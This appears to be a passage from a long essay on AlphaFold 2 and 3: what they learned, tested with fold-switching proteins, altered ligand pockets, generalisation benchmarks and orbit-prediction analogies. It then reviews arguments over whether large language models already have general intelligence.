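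The Evoformer's design also reflects the triangle inequality. If residue A is 4 Å from B, and B is 5 Å from C, then A and C can be at most 9 Å apart. The network updates its representation of each pair of residues using the other two sides of the triangles that include that pair. This makes the distances more likely to be compatible with one another in three-dimensional space.

A second part, the structure module, turns the pair table into coordinates. It treats each residue as a separate rigid piece with a position and an orientation. All the pieces start at the same point, and the module repeatedly moves and rotates them. The chain can break along the way, which lets the module correct one region without rearranging the rest. The module's form of attention works on points in space and gives the same result however the whole protein is turned. Finally, a conventional physics program corrects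 unrealistic bonds and overlapping atoms, but Jumper and colleagues found that this step did not improve the accuracy scores.

AlphaFold 2 then feeds its output back through the network, which Jumper and colleagues call recycling. They trained extra structure modules to read out a shape after every block, which gave them 192 snapshots over four passes. The correct shape of one protein appeared within the first few blocks, but for ORF8, a difficult coronavirus protein, the network kept rearranging the parts until almost the end.

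The system also estimates its own accuracy for every residue on a scale from 0 to 100. Across 10,795 protein chains from after the training cutoff, the average estimate had a correlation of 0.76 with the true accuracy. Biologists need these estimates because they usually don't know the correct structure when they use the system.

Jumper and colleagues trained the network on laboratory structures released by April 2018. They then used it to predict structures for about 350,000 other sequences, kept the confident predictions and trained a new network on these and the laboratory structures. They also hid some residues in the alignments and trained the network to fill them in, much as developers trained the language model BERT to fill in missing words. The main training took about 11 days on 128 processor cores, which DeepMind called modest by the standards of large AI models.

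Attention, filling in missing items and training a network on its own predictions are general machine-learning techniques, and recycling resembles methods from computer vision. The knowledge of proteins is in the alignments, the rigid backbone pieces, the side-chain angles and the penalties for impossible bonds. The triangle updates are less specific to proteins, since they would suit any problem about distances in space. The alignments are particularly important, because accuracy falls substantially when a protein has fewer than about 30 related sequences, although more than about 100 add little.

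### What AlphaFold 3 changed

A user can give a language model a new task by writing an instruction, but engineers had to redesign AlphaFold 2 before it could handle molecules other than proteins. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes the redesigned system, which predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs.

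They replaced the Evoformer with a simpler network, the pairformer, which works mainly on pairs. Only four blocks still process the alignment. They also replaced the structure module with a diffusion model, the kind of network that many image generators use. In training, the diffusion model learns to recover the correct atom positions after random noise has been added to them. To make a prediction, it starts from random positions and removes the noise step by step. This design doesn't need rigid backbone pieces or a built-in treatment of rotation, and it needs much less special handling of chemical bonds.

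One drawback of the change is that AlphaFold 3 sometimes predicts a plausible structure for a region that has no fixed shape. Abramson and colleagues reduced this problem by adding predictions from an earlier AlphaFold system to the training data. Another drawback is that, in a test on drug-like molecules, 4.4% of AlphaFold 3's predictions had the wrong handedness, like a left glove in place of a right one.

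AlphaFold 3 had little room to improve on AlphaFold 2 for single proteins. *Boosting AlphaFold protein tertiary structure prediction through MSA engineering* compared the two on 12 single-chain targets from CASP16, the 2024 contest. AlphaFold 3 averaged 0.838 and AlphaFold 2 0.825, on a scale where 1 is perfect. With so few targets, the difference could easily be due to chance. AlphaFold 3's clearest advance is that it covers more kinds of molecules.

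### Whether the result made AGI look closer

AlphaFold 2's success prompted a discussion on LessWrong, a forum where many members write about AI risk. adamShimi (2020), in *[Linkpost] AlphaFold*, called it a useful application that didn't really improve AI capabilities, unlike the language model GPT-3, which seemed to increase the risk directly. The commenter dxu considered AlphaFold 2 another reason to expect shorter AI timelines, as DeepMind's game-playing systems AlphaGo and AlphaZero had been. James_Miller expected an indirect effect, because a famous success could attract money and talent to AI. adamShimi agreed but replied that this is true of any advance in AI.

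Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, noted that as early as 2008 he had predicted that superintelligence would solve protein folding. Some people had doubted that the problem could be solved at all, but AlphaFold 2 solved it while far below superintelligence. If other problems that seem to require superintelligence are similar, AI may reach important abilities earlier than people expect.

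One reply was that AlphaFold 2 had not entirely solved the problem. It relies on related sequences from other species, which make the task easier but don't exist for a protein invented from scratch. It also doesn't solve the still harder problem of designing a protein to perform a given chemical function in a living cell. This objection weakens Yudkowsky's example considerably, because the problem AlphaFold 2 solved may be much easier than the one people had in mind when they talked about superintelligence.

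Yudkowsky also claimed that AlphaFold 2 had surprised people who expect gradual progress. Another commenter checked this loosely against Metaculus, a forecasting site whose users tended to expect gradual progress. Since early 2019, they had put the probability of a protein-folding breakthrough by 2031 above 80%. This suggests that the breakthrough itself was not a great surprise, although AlphaFold 2 did not meet the question's strict definition of one.

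The commenter added that the early date probably did surprise the forecasters, and the date is what matters for timelines. If the forecasters had spread an 80% chance evenly over 12 years, they would have given only about 13% to the first two years. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who works on the same problem, was certainly surprised. In 2018 he had expected scores above 90 for most targets only in the late 2020s, and in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020) he wrote that he had never expected to see such a rapid scientific advance.

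A surprise like this may mean that AI is advancing faster than experts thought, or that this particular problem was easier than they thought. AlQuraishi concluded that it was in some ways easier than the field had anticipated. The more of the surprise this explains, the less reason there is to expect AGI sooner. dxu's update is therefore reasonable if it is small, and it would be better supported if AI had beaten expert forecasts on many unrelated problems.

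### The argument for specialization

Goldfeder and colleagues instead present AlphaFold as the prime example of what developers gain by concentrating a system's design, data and testing on one task. They think an AI that also had to fold laundry would probably be worse at predicting protein structures than a specialist.

They argue from the No Free Lunch theorem that a method can do well on proteins only if its assumptions suit proteins. They also point to "negative transfer", in which training a network on several tasks makes it worse at some of them because the tasks have to share its capacity. Finally, computing power is limited, and whatever developers use for other tasks, such as laundry, is unavailable for proteins.

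The theorem supports less than they want it to, because it implies that AlphaFold needs suitable assumptions, but a broader system could have them too. Real tasks also share patterns, so learning one can help with another. Nielsen (2023), in *How is AI impacting science?*, mentions a common speculation that ChatGPT became better at programming because its developers trained it on large amounts of ordinary text as well as code. He presents this as gossip, so it is weak evidence, but it illustrates why only experiments can show whether an extra task helps or hurts.

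AlphaFold 3, which handles DNA, RNA and drugs as well as proteins, is a partial test of whether extra tasks always make a system worse at proteins. Abramson and colleagues report that it substantially outperformed strong specialist methods in all but one category. It was also more accurate on protein complexes than AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold 2 that DeepMind had trained specifically for them. This counts against the idea that extra tasks always hurt, but the design changed at the same time, so the result doesn't show that they helped.

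Training on many kinds of molecule involved compromises. Some abilities peaked early and then declined while others were still improving, so Abramson and colleagues adjusted the mix of training data and chose a stopping point using a weighted average of the scores. They attribute the decline mainly to overfitting, in which a network learns the details of a small dataset too closely. AlphaFold 3 also did worse than the best team on a small set of RNA targets from the 2022 contest, though that team had help from human experts. Even so, its results count against the view that a narrower system is always better. They are little evidence about unrelated tasks such as laundry, because every task AlphaFold 3 performs concerns the structure of molecules.

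Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a broad system might match a specialist if it develops specialized parts and sends each problem to the right one. This exception makes their claim hard to test, because if a general model matched AlphaFold, they could say that part of it had become a specialist. The exception also matters little for definitions of AGI based on what a system can do, since those don't restrict how the system divides its work.

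They also accept the "bitter lesson", the observation that methods which benefit from more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. They expect developers to need less knowledge of proteins over time but still benefit from focusing on them. AlphaFold 3 fits this prediction fairly well. It has fewer protein-specific parts than AlphaFold 2, but its developers still trained it only to predict molecular structures.

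### Language models and protein specialists

ESMFold uses a large language model trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary text. According to *AI-Assisted WES Variant Interpretation in Neurodevelopmental Disorders*, a review of tools for interpreting genetic tests, it predicts a structure directly from a single sequence and depends less on alignments than AlphaFold 2 does. ESMFold shows that language-model techniques are versatile, but it is a specialist system because it has learned only about proteins.

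A general language model could also run AlphaFold as a tool. The combination would predict structures as accurately as AlphaFold does, even if the language model could not predict any by itself. Goldfeder and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which engineers build strong specialists and combine them where necessary.

Whether a language model combined with AlphaFold counts as one general system depends on the definition. It would count under a definition based on what a system can do, if tools are allowed. Under Chollet's definition, which is based on how efficiently a system learns new skills, AlphaFold would be built-in knowledge and would earn the language model no credit. The language model could still earn credit for choosing the right protein, noticing a low confidence score or planning a useful experiment. To measure its contribution, researchers could give the same biological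 problems to the language model with and without AlphaFold, and to a simple program that runs AlphaFold in a fixed way.

### What the contest is evidence for

AlphaFold 2's CASP results are strong evidence that its method works on proteins whose structures nobody had published. Soon afterwards, *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* described RoseTTAFold, a network from other researchers that uses related ideas and approaches AlphaFold 2's accuracy in CASP14. This suggests that the ideas mattered more than anything only DeepMind had, such as its budget or computers.

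The contest is weaker evidence about how hard the task was. Lupas and colleagues wonder whether the problem was too hard for the human mind, while AlQuraishi found it easier than expected. Both may be right, because a problem can be very hard for people and still suit a neural network. Bouatta and colleagues point out that protein prediction resembles the game of Go in having an enormous number of possibilities and a clear measure of success. Protein researchers also had a large amount of data, which laboratories had spent decades and billions of dollars producing. Many jobs have no clear measure of success and no comparable data, so success at CASP is a poor guide to how soon AI will do them.

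AlphaFold's win at CASP is almost no evidence that it is general, because a specialist built for the task is at least as likely to win as a general system. The techniques are more general than the system. Researchers used attention for translation before they applied it to proteins, but people had to choose the data and redesign the network to do so. A win at CASP would be much better evidence of generality if it came from a system that nobody had designed or trained to predict protein structures.

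## Experiments on what AlphaFold learned: physical rules or remembered structures

AlphaFold 2's results at CASP don't show how the network predicts a protein's structure. It may have learned something about the forces that fold a protein, or it may match each new sequence to structures in its training data. Either approach can give the right shape for a protein that resembles known ones.

Whether AlphaFold learned physical rules or remembered structures matters when it has to predict proteins unlike its training examples. A pupil who has memorized the multiplication tables up to 12 and a pupil who knows how to multiply give the same answers within those tables, but only the second can work out 37 × 48. Researchers have therefore looked for cases where physics and the remembered structures would lead to different predictions.

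### A learned energy function

A protein generally settles into the shape with the lowest free energy, which depends on the forces acting on its atoms. A program that could calculate this energy for any shape and search through enough shapes could in principle find the right one without information about related proteins. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, suggested that AlphaFold 2 has learned an approximate energy function and needs the alignment of related sequences mainly to find the right region to search. They use "energy" to mean a score that is best near the true structure and roughly tracks how likely each shape is, and they don't claim that it equals the physical free energy.

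To test the idea, they withheld the alignments. For each of 133 proteins, they gave AlphaFold 2 the sequence and thousands of candidate structures of varying quality, one at a time. They removed each candidate's own sequence and most of its side-chain atoms so that AlphaFold 2 could not get the answer from them. They then scored each candidate by multiplying AlphaFold 2's two confidence estimates by the similarity between the candidate and the structure AlphaFold 2 returned.

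The scores ranked the candidates almost correctly, with an average rank correlation with true accuracy of 0.925, where 1 is a perfect ordering. The correlation was 0.831 for DeepAccNet, a neural network built to judge structures, and 0.760 for the hand-designed energy function of the Rosetta program. Without an alignment or a candidate, AlphaFold 2 predicted the same proteins badly, with an average similarity to the true structure of 0.408 out of 1. It could therefore identify good structures that it could not find unaided.

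AlphaFold 2's training data may have included some of the 133 structures, but the method also worked on targets from the 2020 CASP contest, where it outperformed every method that teams had entered for judging predicted structures. Choosing between two real structures is a harder test than rejecting a poor candidate, which often looks unlike any real protein. A network could reject such a candidate based on what proteins generally look like, without having learned anything about the forces.

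### Proteins that switch shape

Some proteins have two stable shapes and switch between them, for example when they bind another molecule. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, reasoned that a network should find both shapes if it had learned the energetics. They tested 92 such proteins with several versions of AlphaFold 2, with AlphaFold 3 and with two techniques for producing more varied predictions. In more than 280,000 predictions, they found both shapes for only 32 of the 92 proteins, although both were probably in the training data for most of them. On its own, AlphaFold 3 found both for seven. The researchers then made about 280,000 further predictions for seven proteins whose second shape was not in the training data, and counted one success.

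They also applied Roney and Ovchinnikov's scoring method to 76 of the 92 proteins to see whether it favored the more stable shape. It did so half the time, which is no better than chance.

A bacterial protein called RfaH provides the clearest evidence of memorization. One end of the resting protein forms a bundle of helices, but it folds into a sheet when researchers make it on its own. Chakravarty and colleagues gave AlphaFold 2 only the sequence of this end, with no alignment and no recycling, and all 25 predictions wrongly had the helical shape found in the structure of the whole protein. The team found similar signs of memorization in a few other proteins, but a few cases can't show how much memorization contributes to AlphaFold's predictions in general.

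AlphaFold's design may explain some of its failures, since its developers built it to predict one structure and it has no input for conditions such as temperature that can determine which shape a protein takes. The energy gap between two natural shapes may also be much smaller than the gap between a real structure and a poor candidate. But missing information doesn't fully explain the failures, because AlphaFold 3 still did poorly when Chakravarty and colleagues gave it many of the proteins' binding partners. Newer deep-learning models also tend to predict one dominant shape and often struggle with the alternative, according to the review *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*.

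*Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* supports a position between physics and pure memory. AlphaFold accurately predicted which proteins bind to the protein LC8, and its scores correlated with the measured strength of binding. The paper concludes that AlphaFold learned an energy function, but one that probably resembles the natural one only near its low points, which correspond to stable shapes. Such a function could distinguish a stable shape from a distorted version of it but not help compare two different stable shapes. That would explain both the 0.925 correlation and the chance-level result.

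### Altering a binding site

AlphaFold 3 can predict the structure of a protein together with a ligand, a molecule that attaches to it. Biologists call this co-folding. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar models, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1, on proteins altered so that the ligand should no longer bind.

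Their main example is the human enzyme CDK2, which binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP has a negatively charged tail, and positively charged amino acids in the enzyme's pocket hold it in place. In the input sequence, Masters and colleagues replaced all 11 residues whose side chains come within 3.5 Å of the ATP with phenylalanine, which is bulky, uncharged and water-repelling. This removes the attraction and fills the pocket, so the ATP should no longer bind.

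In a physical simulation, ATP was bound 61% of the time in the original protein and never in the altered one. Yet all four co-folding models placed it in or near the original binding pocket, and RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 placed it entirely inside. Several predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

| Change to the 11 residues | Share of time ATP is bound in the simulation | Predictions of the four models |
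|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | ATP in the pocket, 0.2 to 2.2 Å from its true position |
| All to glycine, the smallest amino acid | 42% | ATP still in the pocket, in much the same position |
| All to phenylalanine | 0% | ATP inside the old pocket or close to it |
| Each to an amino acid unlike the original | 0% | ATP still in the pocket, with little change in position |

The glycine result is weaker evidence than the others. Glycine has almost no side chain, so the pocket stays open, and the simulation suggests that ATP would often still bind there.

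The models' training data included CDK2 with ATP but not a second example, the protein MEK1 with a drug-like inhibitor. Three of the four models still kept the inhibitor in nearly the same position through all three alterations. Masters and colleagues then altered 285 complexes and ran them through AlphaFold 3. Where AlphaFold 3 had placed the ligand correctly in the original protein, it left the ligand there more than half the time after each kind of alteration.

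The models responded somewhat better to changes in the ligand. Masters and colleagues added small chemical groups called methyls to glucose, one at a time. In their simulation, the glucose was bound 91% of the time before any were added, 81% with one methyl, 6% with two and never with three. AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom moved the glucose out of its pocket gradually. Chai-1 moved it out after the first methyl. The researchers count this as the expected response, although their simulation suggests the glucose should usually have stayed. When they replaced ATP's negatively charged tail with increasingly positive groups, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 eventually moved part of the molecule away. These responses are consistent with partial knowledge of charge and crowding.

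The altered proteins may also not be a fair test. Masters and colleagues point out that changing a few residues probably doesn't change which related sequences and structures the database search finds. Much of the model's input then still describes the original protein, so a similar prediction is unsurprising. Developers also train these models on complexes in which the ligand binds, so the models get few examples of ligands that don't. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how accurate the models are on ordinary proteins, but it does show that a plausible prediction from these models is poor evidence that a ligand will bind.

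*Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) tested less drastic changes, comparing predictions with laboratory measurements of how much changing a single amino acid deforms a protein. AlphaFold 3 and the newer Boltz-2 also had limited accuracy on these, particularly for the most disruptive changes.

### Accuracy away from the training data

Testing models on natural complexes avoids the objection about artificial inputs. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) introduced Runs N' Poses, a benchmark of 2,600 protein–ligand complexes that laboratories had released after the models' training cutoff in September 2021. The paper rates each complex from 0 to 100 by its similarity to the closest complex in the training data. The rating is the product of the match between the pockets and the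 match between the ligands' positions and chemical features, so an 80% pocket match and a 50% ligand match give a rating of 40.

AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Protenix all became less accurate as complexes became less similar to the training examples. When Škrinjar and colleagues gave a conventional physics-based program the correct protein structure, it placed ligands about equally well at every level of similarity, so the unfamiliar complexes were not physically harder. For familiar complexes, copying the ligand's position from the most similar training example came close to AlphaFold 3's accuracy on one of their measures. This comparison overstates how well copying works, because the researchers used the correct answer to choose which example to copy, but it shows that a model may need little physics to score well.

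The models usually found the right pocket but placed the ligand incorrectly inside it. They did better with molecules that occur in many different proteins, which suggests that a shortage of varied examples is part of the problem.

*On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* gives AlphaFold 3's headline success rate on PoseBusters, a standard benchmark, as 80.5%. Škrinjar and colleagues calculate that 87% of the complexes in PoseBusters have a similarity rating above 50, so the score mostly measures performance on complexes similar to those in the training data.

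Their criticism does not extend to AlphaFold 2's predictions of single proteins. They credit AlphaFold 2 with generalizing to difficult proteins that had no relatives of known structure, and attribute this to the evolutionary clues in billions of protein sequences. Ligands have no comparable evolutionary record, so memorization in AlphaFold 3's ligand predictions is little reason to think that AlphaFold 2 succeeded at CASP by memorizing structures.

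Later models have made uneven progress. Boltz-2 was trained on more than 25,000 additional database entries but did not generalize noticeably better than Boltz-1. A version of Boltz-1 that applies physical constraints during prediction fixed most of the physically impossible structures, but it was still less accurate on structures that were less similar to its training data.

Isomorphic Labs (2026), a drug-design company that grew out of Google DeepMind, had more success with a system called IsoDDE. It succeeded on about half of the least familiar Runs N' Poses complexes, those rated 20 or below, compared with roughly 23% for AlphaFold 3. The earlier failures were therefore not a fixed limit of AI structure prediction. The score alone doesn't show whether IsoDDE has learned more physics, because more varied training data could also raise it. Testing IsoDDE on altered binding sites would help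 separate the two explanations.

### Planetary orbits, where the rule is known

No one has a simple formula that turns a protein's sequence into its shape, so it is hard to say exactly what a network should have learned. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ran a cleaner test on the motion of planets. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also applies to many other problems:

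F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

Here F is the force between the sun and a planet, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. The researchers then trained it further on a few correct values of the gravitational force and had it predict the remaining values. If the network already represented the masses and distances in Newton's law, those examples should have been enough for it to predict the others correctly.

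Given 1% of the force values for our solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test, the researchers used software to search for the formula that best matched the network's force predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. The software found a different formula each time, and all five were wrong. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. As a control, the researchers gave a very simple learning method the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same search recovered Newton's law in all five samples. The control shows that the search works, but not that a network could have extracted those quantities from the orbits.

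Vafa and colleagues also tested three leading language models of the time, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, labelling the forces only as "outcomes". Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other moments were poor, although their training text must have included Newton's law many times. Evidently, a model trained on text containing a rule doesn't always apply it when the prompt doesn't name it. The test covered only five solar systems, however, and much stronger models have since replaced these three.

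In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the transformer's failure partly to the format of its input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. At the start of training, neighboring bins were as unrelated as distant ones, and after training the network's representation of positions was still too distorted to give accurate distances. Liu and colleagues entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead. They also added noise during training to stop small errors from building up, and varied how many past positions the network received.

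With 100 past positions, the network's internal values encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (about 0.998 on a scale where 1 is perfect) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two past positions, the pattern reversed, and the force reached about 0.999. The reason is that, over a short time Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

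A network given two positions has everything in this formula except the acceleration, which comes from the force, so it has to compute the acceleration. A network given 100 positions can fit an ellipse and extend the curve. The ellipse-fitting network also made more accurate long-range predictions, so a developer who selected networks by accuracy alone would have chosen the one that represented the force less well.

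Liu and colleagues show that an ordinary transformer can represent Newton's force, but they limited the input to two positions because they already knew that the law needs no more. Their task was also easier, because the sun's pull at a given distance was the same in every simulation, whereas the original experiment varied the masses. And reading a quantity from a network's internal values doesn't prove that the network uses it. Vafa and colleagues designed their test to avoid that problem by looking at how the network handles a new task.

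An alignment of related sequences may let AlphaFold predict protein structures well without accurately representing the physical forces, just as a long record of past positions let a network predict orbits well without accurately representing the force. This is only an analogy, but it fits the results for altered binding sites, where the alignment stayed the same while the physics changed.

### Why a learned rule would not make AlphaFold general

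These experiments measure how far an ability extends within one domain. If a future version of AlphaFold found both shapes of every fold-switching protein, stopped placing ligands in pockets that can no longer bind them, and stayed accurate on entirely unfamiliar drugs, biologists would have good reason to trust it where no examples exist. But a specialized system could do all this as easily as a general one, so success, like the CASP win, would be almost no evidence of generality.

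Failure would also be weak evidence against general intelligence. Most people couldn't say where ATP binds on CDK2, and few would count that against their general intelligence.

The results matter more for the argument that AlphaFold's techniques could lead to general systems. If networks reliably discovered underlying rules by learning to predict, a network trained on enough subjects might learn principles that carry over to new ones. The orbit experiments show that a network can predict accurately without learning such a rule, and that a small change in the input can determine whether it learns one. A system that handles many subjects might therefore do so because its training data is varied, and have little ability to go beyond that data. Testing this requires tasks from outside the training data altogether. A language model can at least attempt such tasks, but AlphaFold cannot accept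 them as input.

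## Broad trials of language models: the case that general intelligence is already here

A language model accepts almost any task that can be put into words, so researchers can test its generality directly by giving it many unrelated tasks. A Microsoft team led by Sébastien Bubeck did this with an early version of GPT-4. In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the team published a 155-page paper, "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". No major technology company had made such a bold claim in a paper before.

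### The "Sparks" paper

Bubeck's team made up tasks that often combined unrelated subjects. A New York Times report reprinted by Khaleej Times describes several. The researchers asked GPT-4 for a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many primes, and for a letter in Gandhi's voice supporting an electron's campaign for US president. They also asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-4 suggested arranging the eggs on the book in three rows and laying the laptop on top, which would give the next layer a flat surface.

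In another test, GPT-4 wrote a program that drew a unicorn. The researchers deleted the code for the horn, and GPT-4 restored the horn when asked to make the program draw a unicorn again. Memory alone is a less plausible explanation for this than for the first drawing, because GPT-4 had to work out from the remaining code where the horn belonged.

The paper concluded that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI, as quoted in Fox Business' *Microsoft researchers say GPT-4 shows 'sparks' of human-level performance*. Critics objected first to OpenAI's secrecy about how it had trained the model. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 gave no details of the training data or method, according to VentureBeat. Marcus argued in *The Sparks of AGI?* that nobody outside the company could therefore check whether the model was generalizing to new cases. He added that OpenAI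 had begun to train on users' experiments, so a task might no longer be new to the model once someone had tried it.

The proof about primes illustrates the difficulty, because Euclid's version appears in many textbooks and probably only the combination of proof and verse was new. Combining two familiar things on request is a real ability, but it is much weaker evidence of general intelligence than finding a new proof.

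The selection of examples is another problem. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University pointed out that "Sparks" itself called its approach subjective and informal. If a system succeeds at 30% of tasks, researchers who try 200 will have about 60 successes to show. "Sparks" also acknowledged failures, including at complex planning, but a collection of examples does not give a success rate. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) also found that trivial changes to simple tasks, which make no difference to people, shifted GPT-4's accuracy by more than the usual margin of error.

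Outsiders could not repeat the experiments, because the team had used a version of the model that OpenAI had not yet trained to avoid harmful content. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, described the public version as less powerful. Anyone with access to the public version could still see that one system attempted law, medicine, programming and poetry. The paper therefore gave fairly good evidence of breadth, but its claim that performance was "strikingly close to human-level" needed support from systematic comparisons with people.

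### Tasks nobody trained the model to do

Later in 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. In their view, a narrow system performs the tasks its engineers chose and trained it for, while a general one also performs tasks the engineers never envisioned. They describe five kinds of breadth: topics, tasks, languages, types of input such as text and images, and "instructability", the ability to take on a new task from a description or a few examples.

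Instructability matters most to their argument, because it extends a model's range beyond its training text to whatever a user can describe. In one of their examples, a user asks for "equiantonyms", which they define as opposites with the same number of letters, such as "give" and "take", so the model has to work from the definition. The writer Robin Sloan, whom Willison (2026) quotes, places AlphaFold in a long line of systems, each trained for a particular purpose, and considers language models the exception.

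Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compare the chatbots of 2023 to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but people could program it for many purposes, and it now counts as the first general-purpose electronic computer. The comparison rightly separates generality from level of performance. It is weaker as evidence that the chatbots were general, because engineers could work out from ENIAC's design what it could compute, but nobody can tell from a language model's design which tasks it will do well. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also claim that the models did nearly any measurable language task "competently", which was generous for systems that, as they acknowledge, made simple arithmetic mistakes. Morris and colleagues rated the same generation of chatbots one level below "Competent".

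By 2026 Agüera y Arcas had an explanation for this breadth. He suggested to Musser that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. The phrase echoes computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if every other problem in the class can be translated into it. Computer scientists prove such results, whereas his claim is an empirical conjecture. He accepts that it doesn't hold for people, who can lose their language to brain damage and still do math or play chess, but he claims that language models don't separate language from reasoning so cleanly. He told the Poggio Lab at MIT that he "absolutely did not expect" next-token prediction to produce general intelligence, so his explanation came after the observation and still needs to be tested.

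### The argument in *Nature*

In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues made a more systematic case in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* The four researchers work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They require both breadth, across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within those fields. They assume that humans have general intelligence and that any exact threshold would be arbitrary.

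They then reject four other requirements, which Johnson, writing for the University of California, lists as perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike way of thinking, and superhuman abilities. No individual person would meet the first two.

Their next premise is that people should judge machines as they judge one another, by behavior, without examining their inner workings. Chen and colleagues describe three tiers of evidence. The lowest, which they call the Turing-test level, consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold-medal results in student olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields and competent creative work. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. They conclude that leading models have reached the first two tiers and have general intelligence insofar as individual humans do.

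Anyone who accepts these premises will find the conclusion hard to avoid, so the case depends heavily on the authors' replies to critics who want to add requirements. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes several of these replies.

| Objection to language models | Answer from Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|
| They have no model of the world | A world model only requires the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different |
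| They have no body | People would call an alien intelligent if it communicated only by radio, and Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence |
| They form no goals of their own | The Oracle of Delphi, imagined as always accurate, would be intelligent even if it spoke only when asked |
| They make things up | People have false memories and often assert them confidently |
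| They need too much data | A chess master who took ten years to reach a standard plays as well as one who took a year |

### Autonomy and the changing definition

Will Conner, a commenter on Daily Nous, thinks the answer about goals is far too quick. He considers it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. Someone who holds that view will deny that the oracle has general intelligence, so the example assumes what the authors need to show. Conner also thinks they misread the objection about bodies, which is that intelligence may require responding to feedback from an environment. Hawking did this all his life.

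Conner doesn't prove that autonomy is necessary either, but Chen and colleagues' definition gives his view some support. Human cognitive tasks include choosing a research question and noticing that a project needs a new aim. If models can't do these unless a person prompts them, that counts against the claim that they can do "almost all" cognitive tasks, whether or not autonomy is part of intelligence. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that even AI agents typically act only after a user triggers a task.

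Daniel Story, another commenter, found an inconsistency in the definition. The paper defines general intelligence by what humans can do but dismisses the demand for physical skills as biased toward humans. Limiting the claim to tasks that don't require a body could fix this. The claim would still be important, but easier to satisfy.

### Whether behavior is enough

The philosopher Tim Maudlin rejects the premise about behavior. In principle, a huge look-up table could store a good reply to every possible conversation, and nobody would call it intelligent. He concludes that how a system produces its answers matters, just as a shopper who knows that a store sells realistic fake fruit should stop judging the fruit by its looks.

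The example shows that giving good answers is different from being intelligent, but it is much weaker evidence about language models, because no real system could work that way. With only 26 letters and a space, there are about 10^143 possible 100-character messages, compared with roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. A system small enough to exist has to exploit patterns in language and in the subjects people discuss. Maudlin replies that language models prove an unintelligent system can be small, but this assumes that they are unintelligent.

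In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) distinguishes people from machines on different grounds. He argues that because engineers built language models to predict tokens, that mechanism already explains their behavior and there is no need to infer intelligence. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) answers this kind of argument by pointing out that evolution's objectives, survival and reproduction, are equally simple, yet they led to human cognition. Knowing a system's training objective also doesn't explain how it solves a particular problem. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* article, told Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

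Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, also want evidence about mechanisms. They note that psychologists trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and that the pigeons succeeded on new photographs without showing any flexible reasoning. They also cite a comparison of how people and language models rate news sources. The ratings often matched, but when the evidence was mixed or incomplete, people frequently withheld judgment while the models tended to answer confidently.

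That comparison supports their warning about tests that record only the final answer. But the difference was found by observing behavior under more revealing conditions, as Chen and colleagues recommend. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI, and appeal to the older definition by Legg and Hutter. That definition requires success in a wide range of environments, which a few exams can't establish. But it is purely behavioral, so it doesn't support a requirement about mechanisms.

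### Unequal resources and uneven abilities

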